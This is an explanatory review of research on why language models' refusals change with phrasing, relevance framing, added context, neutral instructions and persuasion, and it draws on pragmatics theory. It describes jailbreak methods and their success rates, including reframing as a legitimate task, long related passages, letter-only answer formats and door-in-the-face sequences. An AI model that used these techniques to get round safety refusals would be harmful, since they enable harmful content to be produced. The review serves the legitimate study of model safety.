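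A hypothetical or past-tense version may also ask for something slightly different from the original command, so the difference in meaning could explain part of the gap. To look for a grammatical cause, Klerings and colleagues examined Gemma-2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. They found a feature that responds to commands, then changed its strength while the model processed a prompt.

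Amplifying the command feature made the model refuse all 97 harmful non-command prompts it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features had the same effect on only 18.2% of prompts on average, so the refusals were not just the result of disturbing the model. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless look-alike prompts it had answered before.

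Suppressing the feature had much less effect. Of the 100 harmful commands the model had refused, it stopped refusing 23 and gave a harmful answer to only 8. In one case, the model was asked for an essay in favour of a terrible idea and wrote a lament about its consequences instead.

The results fit a sum with a threshold better than the soft "AND-gate" that Klerings and colleagues describe, in which refusal depends on harmful meaning and commanding form together. Most refusals survived when the command signal was suppressed, whereas a strict AND-gate would stop producing refusals once either condition was absent. Suppose a model refuses when its harm signal and command signal add up to more than 10, and phrasing a request as a command adds 3. The model refuses a borderline request with a harm signal of 9 if it is phrased as a command, because the total is 12, but answers it if it is phrased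 as a question. It refuses a plainly harmful request with a harm signal of 13 in either form, so suppressing the command signal makes no difference. Amplifying the command signal enough will push almost any request over the threshold, including some harmless ones.

The method may have widened the difference. For amplification, Klerings and colleagues chose the setting that raised the refusal signal most. For suppression, they chose the gentlest setting that met their target, to avoid garbling the reply. They also found other features that could induce refusals, and these remained active when they suppressed a single feature.

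The pattern was similar on two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Amplifying a feature related to instructions changed more than 97% of harmful answers into refusals on both models. Suppressing it changed 23.0% of refusals into compliance on Qwen and 3.1% on Llama.

This sensitivity probably comes from training data dominated by commands. In three public training collections, commands made up 59% to 87% of the final sentences of prompts, depending on the collection and training stage. Klerings and colleagues tested this explanation by finetuning a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained for chat, using two different sets of refusals. When the model was trained only on refusals of commands, the attack success rate over ten tries was 0% for commands and 85% for conditionals. When it was trained on refusals of requests in mixed forms, the rate was 23% for commands and 8%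 for conditionals. The training data clearly affected which forms the model refused, although the mixed set made it worse at refusing commands than the command-only set did.

Klerings and colleagues also tested whether rewording a request hides its harm from the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe was only moderately accurate, at about 70% in every grammatical form, compared with 50% for guessing. But they found no sign that the model represented harm less clearly in the forms it refused less often, so "unwitting accomplice" may be the wrong description of the model, at least for these requests.

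### Short phrases before the request

Some experiments avoid the problem of rewriting by putting a short phrase in front of the unchanged request. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, wrote 400 such phrases of 3 to 19 words and sorted them into 13 strategies, including claims of authority, appeals to urgency, reminders of past favours and fictional settings.

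Geng and colleagues tested the phrases by giving five open models pairs of harmless instructions that contradicted each other. In one pair, one instruction asked for a description of museum nights that stressed only their educational value, and the other asked for a description that stressed only their entertainment value. With no phrase added, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then placed a phrase before the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only that instruction.

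Nonsense text in the same position also changed the models' choices. Compared with nonsense, meaningful phrases increased the share of replies that followed the second instruction by 43% to 233%, depending on the model. The strategies ranked in much the same order across models. Reminders of favours, claims of official status and blunt override commands were the strongest, while hypothetical settings and claims that other assistants had agreed were the weakest. The ten best phrases made models follow the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases, and the ten worst in fewer than 11%.

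The strategies closest to relevance framing, such as stating a legitimate purpose for the task, were in the group with the least influence overall. Geng and colleagues suspect that they underestimated this group, because a generic eight-word phrase cannot supply a scenario that fits the specific request. They also deliberately avoided harmful requests, so their experiment measured which instruction a model prioritizes and did not directly test refusals.

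With harmful requests, the order can reverse, so that presenting a request as a legitimate task works better than a blunt override command. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested a small medical model on 250 items, with no framing and with five kinds of framing. The attack success rate was 29.0% without framing. Two framings that presented the request as a legitimate medical task raised it by 24.0 and 14.7 percentage points, while two override commands had almost no effect. With the most effective framing, 69 items changed from refusal to compliance and 2 changed the other way.

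These results come from a single medical model, which may be unusually responsive to medical tasks. They also varied more with the type of safeguard tested than with the framing. Still, they show that how well an instruction overrides a conflicting instruction does not predict how well it overcomes a refusal. One possible reason is that refusal training often includes crude attempts to override the rules, while legitimate medical questions appear in training with helpful answers.

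An informal experiment found even less support for a general framing effect. It placed nine short phrases, one at a time, before each of the 440 unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and repeated the test 16 times on six open models. Only a phrase asking for the voice of a rigorous expert reliably raised compliance, by 40.5% on the Qwen models and 18.5% on the Llama models compared with the unframed prompts. These are relative changes, so a compliance rate of 20% would rise to about 28% on Qwen. On OpenAI's two open models, the same phrase lowered compliance by 30.0%, and the other eight phrases also lowered it. Flattery, guilt and threats lowered compliance in all three model families.

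The expert phrase asks for a certain kind of answer but does not give the request a legitimate purpose, so even the positive result is not clear evidence that relevance framing affects refusals. There was also no neutral phrase for comparison, so it is unclear whether any added instruction would have lowered compliance on the OpenAI models.

Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, compared persuasive phrases with matched control phrases. It tested seven principles of persuasion on two requests, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a restricted substance. To test authority, for example, one version attributed an endorsement to a famous AI developer and the control attributed it to someone who knew nothing about AI. Across all seven principles, the compliance rate was 33.3% with the control phrases and 72.0% with the persuasive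 ones. The paired prompts were so similar that added length cannot easily explain the difference. However, the persuasive phrases made the request seem more endorsed or more obligatory without making it part of an ordinary task.

Gaps are larger when experiments change more than a phrase. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared analytical and operational prompts about labour that contained the same harmful terms, and found that compliance differed by 84.4 points. This is strong evidence that models do not refuse simply because a harmful word is present. But the prompts also differed in whether they treated the problem as engineering and in the role the user claimed, so the gap cannot be attributed to either change alone.

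### Relevance as a token's contribution

*Hidden in the Request: Explaining Unethical LLM Compliance through Token Relevance* (2026) uses "relevance" in a technical sense, to mean how much a token contributes to the model's output rather than how well a request fits a topic or task.

In the harmless question "Which household cleaners must not be mixed?", the word "not" could have high token relevance even though it isn't about cleaning, because the correct answer would be quite different without it. An article about home safety could make the whole question relevant in the everyday sense but contribute little to the answer.

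One way to calculate token relevance is layer-wise relevance propagation. As *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains, this method starts with a single number from the output, such as the score of one possible next token, and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it. It works backwards layer by layer until each input token has a share. In its basic form, the rule for one layer is:

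Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received from each input. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays the same at every layer, so the tokens' shares add up to the original number. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attention layers, which made it usable on language models.

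*First Token Matters* (2026) used a related method, integrated gradients, to measure how much each token in a harmful request contributed to the difference between the scores of "Okay" and "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, instruction verbs and formatting contributed far more than the words that named the danger. Those harmful words ranked higher among the tokens than they did in ordinary chat models, but instruction and formatting tokens also outweighed them by a wider margin than in chat models.

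This seems to conflict with *Mood Matters*, where amplifying a command feature produced refusals. The models and methods differ, however, and both results could hold if a command makes a model more likely to act on harmless requests and more likely to refuse those it represents as clearly harmful. Attribution scores cannot show whether an instruction verb causes compliance, because they only divide the output among the parts of an unchanged prompt. Testing this requires changing the verb and running the model again.

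## What do psychological theories of relevance predict?

In *Cannot See the Forest for the Trees*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) attribute part of their jailbreak's success to a "relevance bias" that they think models share with humans. This comparison draws on pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words and the situation. Theories of relevance in pragmatics make fairly definite predictions about how people understand a request, but much weaker ones about whether they will comply.

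### Grice's maxim of relation

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that talk is normally a joint effort, in which people expect each other to contribute whatever the conversation's purpose requires at that stage. He called this the Cooperative Principle. He sorted its maxims into four categories: quantity (give enough information but not too much), quality (be truthful), manner (be clear) and relation. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant."

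Grice illustrated this maxim with someone mixing a cake. The cook does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth would be useful later. Relevance in this sense depends on when a contribution is made as well as on its topic. Grice did not define relevance more precisely. He wrote that the maxim raised questions he found "exceedingly difficult", including how people can legitimately change the subject.

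Grice's maxim of relevance does not imply that a listener should grant every relevant request. One of the ways Grice lists to depart from a maxim is to opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed", and a refusal does this. A pharmacist who won't tell a customer what medicine a neighbour takes has understood the question and may agree that it is relevant, but declines for another reason.

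### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out relevance theory in a 1986 book. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, keep Grice's idea that utterances raise expectations of relevance, but drop the assumption that speakers must be cooperating. They define the relevance of an input, such as a sight or a sentence, by two factors:

- Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the greater its positive cognitive effects.
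- Other things being equal, an input is less relevant the more effort it takes to process.

A positive cognitive effect is a worthwhile change in how someone understands the world. Often it is a true conclusion that the person could only draw by combining new information with existing knowledge. For example, someone who sees a train arriving and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late. Seeing the train is more relevant if it is half an hour late than if it is one minute late, because the person may have to rearrange their day.

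In another of Wilson and Sperber's examples, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She asks her host what is for dinner, and the host could truthfully give any of three answers:

1. "We are serving meat."
2. "We are serving chicken."
3. "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46."

The chicken answer is more relevant than the meat answer because Mary can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than the answer with the arithmetic, which leads to the same conclusions but takes more effort. Wilson and Sperber do not assign numbers to relevance, and their theory allows clear comparisons mainly when either the effects or the effort are about equal.

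They then add two principles. The cognitive principle is that human minds tend to maximise relevance by selecting the inputs likely to be most useful for the effort of processing them. The communicative principle is that anyone who openly addresses a listener conveys a presumption that the message is worth processing and is the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to produce. This holds for dishonest speakers too, because they also need the listener's attention.

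The listener can therefore try interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. Wilson and Sperber support this account with experiments on a well-known reasoning puzzle, in which people see four cards showing 6, 4, E and A. They decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. The right cards are the 6 and the A, but most people choose the 6 alone or the 6 and the E. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) presented the rule as a statement by an engineer who had just repaired a machine that had been wrongly printing an A behind the 6. With this story, a majority chose the right cards. The setting changed how people responded to the same sentence, as it would have to for an analogy with prompts to hold. But the experiment tested how people interpret a rule and gave them no reason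 to refuse the task.

### Predictions for a request that fits its setting

Suppose someone describes a frozen program and then asks "How do I kill it?" The conversation brings the computing sense of "kill" to mind first, and that sense makes the question relevant, so the listener stops looking for other meanings. Relevance theory therefore predicts that a fitting context will reduce over-refusal, because it makes listeners less likely to read an innocent request as harmful.

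It also predicts that order matters. If the description of the frozen program comes after the question, the listener may already have settled on another meaning and will have to revise it. Unrelated text should not help in any position, because it adds effort without making any conclusion easier to reach.

None of these predictions covers a request that is plainly harmful in any setting. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish understanding a message from accepting it. A speaker wants the audience both to understand and to think or act in a certain way, and may achieve only the first. Sperber and colleagues suggest that a message may trigger two parallel processes, one that works out its relevance assuming the speaker is trustworthy and another that checks whether the speaker is.

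Relevance theory predicts jailbreaks only with the extra assumption that a message is checked less carefully when it fits its setting well. The theory leaves some room for this, since Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners have to trust a message tentatively in order to interpret it. They raise the possibility that this trust biases listeners towards accepting the message, but they are discussing beliefs more than requests.

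Some of the evidence they review suggests the opposite. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they accepted whatever they read until they had a chance to reject it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter more to the reader, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. If people check a message more carefully when it is relevant to them, a relevant setting could make refusals more likely, so the theory does not predict even the direction of the effect.

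Experiments on language models count against the prediction about unrelated text. Chu and colleagues found that surrounding a harmful passage with ordinary news text raised the rate of harmful translations on several models. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, even nonsense phrases changed which instruction models followed.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

An experiment on human compliance seems closer to jailbreaks because it measured what people did. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason adds no information, since people use a copying machine to make copies. The favour counted as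 small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues conclude that people follow a script for small requests, roughly "favour plus reason, so comply", and notice only that a reason was given. When the favour is larger, people pay attention to what the reason is.

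The lower rate of agreement to large favours does not fully explain why the empty reason's effect depends on the size of the favour. For small favours, the empty reason raised the odds of agreement from 1.5 to 14, a factor of about 9. The same increase in odds would have raised agreement to large favours from 24% to about 75%, but agreement stayed at 24%.

However, one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses, and the groups were small. The rise from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 and 14 people out of 15. Langer and colleagues' significant result comes from comparing the 15 people who heard no reason with the 31 who heard either kind. Fisher's exact test on only the no-reason and empty-reason groups gives a p-value of about 0.08. The advantage of the real reason for large favours was also not significant at the usual threshold.

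A later paper, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also questioned whether people ignore the content of reasons. It describes four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, one kind of reason lowered compliance, which should not happen if all reasons trigger the same script.

Relevance theory suggests another explanation for the empty reason. A listener who assumes the words are worth hearing will look for a point in them, and may take "I have to make copies" to mean that the need is urgent. People who agreed may have been thinking about the request and giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt. The results for small favours fit both this explanation and mindlessness.

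Langer and colleagues also describe a 1972 study by Langer and Abelson that used the same words in each request for help but changed their order. Compliance varied with the order, and Langer and Abelson argued that the opening words determine which script the listener follows. This is the closest human parallel to rearranging a prompt, but it suggests that the opening of a request matters most, while Dai and Patel found that demonstrations influenced models most when they came last.

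Another experiment by Langer and colleagues suggests that scripts depend on what a person is used to. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory, with a cover letter in one of two styles. They expected the physicians, but not the others, to find one style more familiar. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with the familiar style and 32% of the rest. The other group showed no such preference, returning 20% and 37%, respectively. This is weak evidence, because the differences between individual versions of the letter were not significant, and it concerns habit and form, not relevance. Klerings and colleagues found that models' refusals depend on the grammatical forms in their training data, which is closer to this result than to anything in relevance theory.

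The effect of a larger favour is harder to carry over to models. A person who lets someone copy 20 pages has to wait, but a larger request doesn't delay a model in this way. The nearest equivalent is probably the severity of the harm, in which case framing would work on mildly harmful requests and fail on severely harmful ones. This pattern would not show that models follow scripts, because adding up signals and comparing the total with a threshold would also produce it, and that explanation fits Klerings and colleagues' results.

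### The claim that models have a "relevance bias"

Yang and colleagues used the analogy in an attack that recasts a harmful goal as a set of milder ideas inside an invented scenario. They tested the attack on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and report an average attack success rate of 98.2% over six models.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 96% |
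| Vicuna-13B | 98% |
| ChatGLM3 | 97% |
| InternLM-7B | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% |

All six models date from 2023, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the figures can't be applied to current systems. The average also leaves out Llama 2, on which the attack succeeded 62% of the time. On a separate set of requests, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-4o, a somewhat newer model.

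The high success rate does not show that relevance was the cause. Compared with the direct request, the attack changes the wording, the length, the number of ideas, the apparent purpose and how openly harmful the text is. It also revises prompts that fail, so it gets more than one attempt. Yang and colleagues do not compare relevant and irrelevant scenarios of the same length, or test the same material in different orders. Their main comparison also lacks figures for the direct request.

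Another attack in the same comparison shows that models this weak could fail almost every time without relevance. It translates requests into other languages, which gives them no new purpose, yet it averaged 93.7% on the six models, only 4.5 points lower. An attack based on nested fictional stories averaged 37.8%, so an invented setting was not enough by itself. The comparison cannot rule out some contribution from relevance, because Yang and colleagues took these figures from an earlier benchmark and the attacks differ in many other ways.

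Yang and colleagues varied only one ingredient, the number of ideas they split a request into. They measured how well models could recover the original intention from the pieces. Most models recovered it less than 80% of the time from two pieces, but almost always from six. So the models were able to understand what the user wanted at the setting used in the attack. They may not have worked it out while answering, but the result doesn't support the idea that the attack succeeds by making the goal unrecognisable. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, it leaves open whether the models failed at understanding or at vigilance.

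The psychology that Yang and colleagues cite does not describe the bias either. They define relevance bias as a tendency to give answers closer in meaning to the question, and also as a tendency to respond more strongly to information that matches one's goals. For both definitions, they cite Sperber and Wilson's book and a 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

Sperber and Wilson's relevance is different from closeness in meaning. Telling Mary again that dinner includes chicken would match her question perfectly but be barely relevant, because she already knows. Their principle concerns which inputs people attend to and how they interpret them. They present it as an efficient use of limited attention and don't suggest that it makes people comply. Tversky and Kahneman's article describes biases in estimates of probabilities and quantities. It traces them to three mental shortcuts,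 such as judging an event to be likely because examples come easily to mind. None of the three is a preference for relevant answers.

The same problem affects the other half of their explanation, a "simplicity effect" that supposedly makes models more willing to answer simple requests. One work they cite for it is Langer's 1975 article on the illusion of control, which is about people who overestimate their chances in games of luck.

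The attack also does not match the theory. Yang and colleagues choose the ideas most relevant to the attacker's goal so that the answer will contain useful information. This makes the prompt more relevant to the attacker, but any relevance framing comes from the invented scenario.

### Do models judge relevance as people do?

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested models' sense of relevance directly, using harmless sentences. People usually accept "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off." But "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd to them, even if the TV is almost certainly working, because the socks have nothing to do with it. Psychologists disagree about how much these judgements depend on probability and how much on relevance, meaning whether the first half of the sentence supports the second.

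Orth and colleagues gave four open models 144 of these conditionals, set in 12 everyday situations, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. The first half of each sentence supported the second half, counted against it, or was irrelevant to it. They compared the models' ratings with people's ratings from a 2016 study.

On ratings rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, people rated supporting conditionals 0.19 on average and irrelevant ones −0.25. All four models also rated supporting conditionals higher than irrelevant ones, but their averages for supporting conditionals were lower than people's, ranging from 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-72B.

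Some of this difference could come from probability alone, so Orth and colleagues estimated the effect of relevance separately. Qwen2.5-72B rated supporting conditionals 0.30 higher than irrelevant ones, and Llama-3.1-8B did the same. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was only 0.01. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the difference to 0.19, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.31.

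Relevance clearly influences these models' judgements, but how much depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and does not reliably increase with model size. People were more consistent. A higher probability raised their ratings most when the first half supported the second, whereas some models' ratings rose most steeply when the first half counted against the second.

The experiment has clear limits as a test of the analogy with refusals. The models are older ones, and relevance here means a link between two halves of a statement, not the fit between a request and its setting. Rating a sentence as acceptable is also different from agreeing to do something. The results could still help test the analogy because they measure each model's sensitivity to relevance. If that sensitivity causes framing effects, models with higher scores should change their refusals more when the framing changes.

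Models can also apply theories of relevance when a prompt explains them. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, asked models 520 questions about remarks whose intended meaning differs from their literal meaning, such as irony, metaphors and polite untruths. In some versions, the prompt briefly summarized Grice's theory or relevance theory and told the model to use it in its reasoning.

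The summary of Grice improved every model's accuracy over the better of two ordinary prompts, by 3.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 9.6 points on phi-4. GPT-4o scored higher than people when given the summaries. The summary of relevance theory helped all the models except Llama-3.1-8B, though usually by less. Sato and colleagues suspect that Grice's summary helped more because his theory appears more often in training text, and they do not take the difference as evidence that his theory is better. Naming a theory without explaining it raised scores by about 1 to 3% in larger models.

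These gains suggest that the models did not fully use such reasoning by default. Wilson and Sperber think that people search for relevance automatically and that the human ability to communicate in this way is largely innate. A model that reaches a human-like interpretation after reading a summary of the theory may be following written instructions, so its success may be weak evidence of how it handles an ordinary prompt.

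### Similar behaviour and shared mechanisms

The strongest behavioural parallel between people and models comes from persuasion. In the Wharton experiment, phrases based on principles of human persuasion more than doubled the compliance rate. However, people are more likely to grant a request after refusing a larger one, whereas Haiku 4.5 complied less often when Jordan tried this door-in-the-face technique than it did with the direct request.

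Even if models responded to persuasion exactly as people do, that would not show why. Models learn from human text, in which people often agree after an appeal to authority or a good reason. A model could reproduce this pattern by predicting likely text, without any presumption that a message is worth the effort of processing or any drop in vigilance. The persuasion results are equally consistent with this explanation and with a psychology shared by models and people.

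A mechanism shared by people and language models would have to include the parts that make relevance theory a theory of the mind. Of these, processing effort is the hardest to find in a model. People can give up on a difficult sentence or stop at the first meaning that satisfies them. A standard language model passes every token through the same layers, so a confusing prompt takes no more computation than a clear one of the same length. The model therefore cannot save effort by accepting the first relevant interpretation, at least before it starts to write.

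Reasoning models fit relevance theory more closely than other language models do, because they can write more before answering a difficult prompt. If the theory applied to them, a relevant context should shorten their reasoning about a request, and they should refuse less often when their reasoning is shorter. To separate the effect of relevance from that of familiar wording, a test of these predictions would need contexts with equally common wording that differ only in their relevance to the request.

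## Is it relevance that matters, or any added text?

Putting a request in a relevant setting also makes the prompt longer. If a model then refuses less often, the cause could be the setting's relevance or just the extra text. To separate the two, researchers have to send the same final request alone, with unrelated text, and with related text of the same length and kind. For the question about household cleaners, the related text could be an article about home safety and the unrelated text an article about a football league.

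The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Compliance with unrelated text | Compliance with related text |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant setting weakens refusals | About the same as for the direct request | Higher |
| Any added text weakens refusals | Higher | Higher by the same amount |
| A relevant setting makes the model check the request more carefully | About the same as for the direct request | Lower |
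| The model continues whatever behaviour its prompt shows | Depends on what the text shows an assistant doing | The same as with unrelated text |

When the added text is an earlier turn of the conversation, the model may have answered that turn or refused it. A full test therefore needs related and unrelated versions of both answered and refused turns. The closest studies include only some of these four conditions.

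### Long passages of related and unrelated text

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined harmful requests with long passages of harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% without the passages to 58.8% with passages related to the request. Unrelated passages had much less effect, as we would expect if relevance weakens refusals.

However, the two kinds of text differed in more than topic. The related text was prose that shared important words with the request, while the unrelated text was web-page code. Llama might have responded to the prose or to the repeated words, whatever the topic. An unrelated essay of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

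Related text also had much smaller effects on some other models. It raised the attack success rate from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B refused less often, but the attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, probably because the long prompt made the model worse at the task itself.

Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model mostly ignores unrelated text, so unrelated text leaves its representation of the request unchanged. But in their main experiments the request came before the added text, and with causal attention, later text can't change the representation of earlier text, whether or not it is related. Related text could still draw attention away from the request while the model writes its reply. Measuring the model's attention to the request during the reply, with each kind of text, would test this.

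Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of demonstrations or other text before 50 harmful requests. On Llama-3.1 models, attacks succeeded at least as often with meaningless text or harmless demonstrations as with harmful demonstrations. The result for harmless demonstrations is hard to reconcile with the finding that they lower Llama-3.1-8B's compliance.

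One difference is that Kim and colleagues also put an instruction in these prompts that assigned the model a role and pushed it towards compliance. With a plain instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The added text may therefore have strengthened the effect of the role instruction while having little effect of its own. Attack success also varied with length, typically peaking at around 512 to 1,024 tokens of demonstrations, falling as the prompt grew, and rising again near the maximum.

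The same study compared harmful demonstrations on six topics, such as crime and privacy, and found no consistent difference between them. This doesn't settle whether relevance matters, because Kim and colleagues compared the topics across the whole set of requests. They did not compare demonstrations that matched a request's topic with ones that didn't.

Hadeliya and colleagues compared more kinds of text in their experiments on AI agents. After each harmful task, they added random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia articles and similar material on the task's topic, or a list of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on the harmful tasks when the added text was fiction, followed by the related articles, the random tokens and the other tasks, so the related articles gave no advantage over unrelated prose. However, these scores reflect both the model's willingness to do the tasks and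 its ability to do them, and the researchers did not report refusal rates for each kind of text.

The reported refusal rates for random tokens count against the idea that any added text weakens refusals. The rates for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast moved in opposite directions, GPT-5's stayed very high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell slightly and then jumped near the model's length limit.

### Neutral instructions

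Even a short piece of added text can weaken refusals. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that neutral instructions, meaning ones that have nothing to do with harm, can make models refuse harmful requests less often, across model types and sizes. An instruction to use British spelling, for example, does not give a harmful request a legitimate purpose, so relevance framing cannot explain the effect.

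Other added sentences might not have the same effect. An instruction gives the model another task, and the paper treats the result as a conflict between following instructions and being safe. A useful test would compare the instruction with a neutral statement of the same length, such as a remark about the weather. If only the instruction lowered refusals, the cause would be the extra task rather than added text in general.

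The paper also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using difference-in-means vectors. Researchers calculate these by averaging the model's activity over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over another. For example, subtracting the average for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses gives a vector for refusal. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a vector to its activity while it processes a new prompt, and see whether its behaviour changes.

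The information in the vectors for refusal, harm and instructions only partly overlapped. When a neutral instruction was present, steering with a vector calculated from prompts without instructions was not enough to restore refusals. Steering with some instruction-related vectors that had nothing to do with refusal did restore them.

An invented example, in which a model's activity is just two numbers, shows how a refusal vector could stop working. Without an extra instruction, the activity averages (4, 1) when the model refuses and (1, 1) when it answers, so the refusal vector is the difference, (3, 0). With the instruction, the averages are (1, 4) for refusing and (1, 1) for answering. Adding (3, 0) to the average for answering now gives (4, 1), which is no closer to the new average for refusing. The paper reports evidence of this general kind of shift, although a real model's activity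 has thousands of numbers and the shift may be less complete.

It is less clear why vectors unrelated to refusal worked. They may have cancelled the shift caused by the neutral instruction, restoring the model's usual refusal behaviour, or they may have disturbed the model enough to make it refuse. Even random features produced some refusals in Klerings and colleagues' experiment, so steering with random vectors of the same strength is an important comparison.

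In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a single vector captures refusals of harmful requests across different tasks. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3-1.7B result, in which a refusal vector calculated in one setting failed in another. Both results could hold if changing the task moves the model's activity less than adding an instruction does, or if the models differ.

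In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) identified which part of a longer instruction mattered. They chose questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most attempts when asked without answer options, and gave them to the model as multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence describing the task, with or without an instruction to reply with only a letter.

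They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals to the open-ended questions and 1.7% of its other replies. The probability was about 0.5 with no instruction and between 0.34 and 0.52 with only the sentence about the task. It fell to about 0.05 when they added the instruction about the format. Different wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system message or the user's message. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

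A single sentence had a large effect, so a long prompt is not necessary. But an instruction to reply with only a letter is not neutral, because it rules out a written refusal. A letter also gives the user much less information than a written explanation. The fall from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore does not show how willing the model would be to explain the same hazardous material.

### Related and unrelated refusals

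Jordan's door-in-the-face study is the closest to a full test with earlier turns, because the final request is identical in every condition. It covers nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 60 requests for a critical opinion. One of them asks which advertising agency is, in the model's opinion, the most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The models received each request in four conditions:

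- Alone, as a direct request.
- After a harmless factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer. The models were expected to answer this question.
- After a larger version of the same request, which the models usually refused. It asked for a ranking of every agency, a claim that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult to anyone who disagreed.
- After a larger version of a different request, on another topic, which the models also usually refused.

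Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on every model and counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it that way.

| Model | Direct request | After a related harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
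| Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for the harmless question come from the main set of conversations, and the other figures come from the set that compared the two kinds of refusal. Compliance with the direct request differed by at most about two points between the sets. In the main set, a related refusal raised compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models complied with the direct request at similar rates.

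These results show that relevance does not always weaken refusals. The harmless question was on the same topic as the final request, yet it lowered compliance on every model. A related refusal also lowered compliance substantially on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They are also evidence that the relevance of an earlier refusal matters, not just its presence. Compliance was higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. If each model were equally likely to differ in either direction, all nine would differ in the same direction only once in 256 times. Models from the same company are not fully independent, so the true probability of such agreement by chance is higher.

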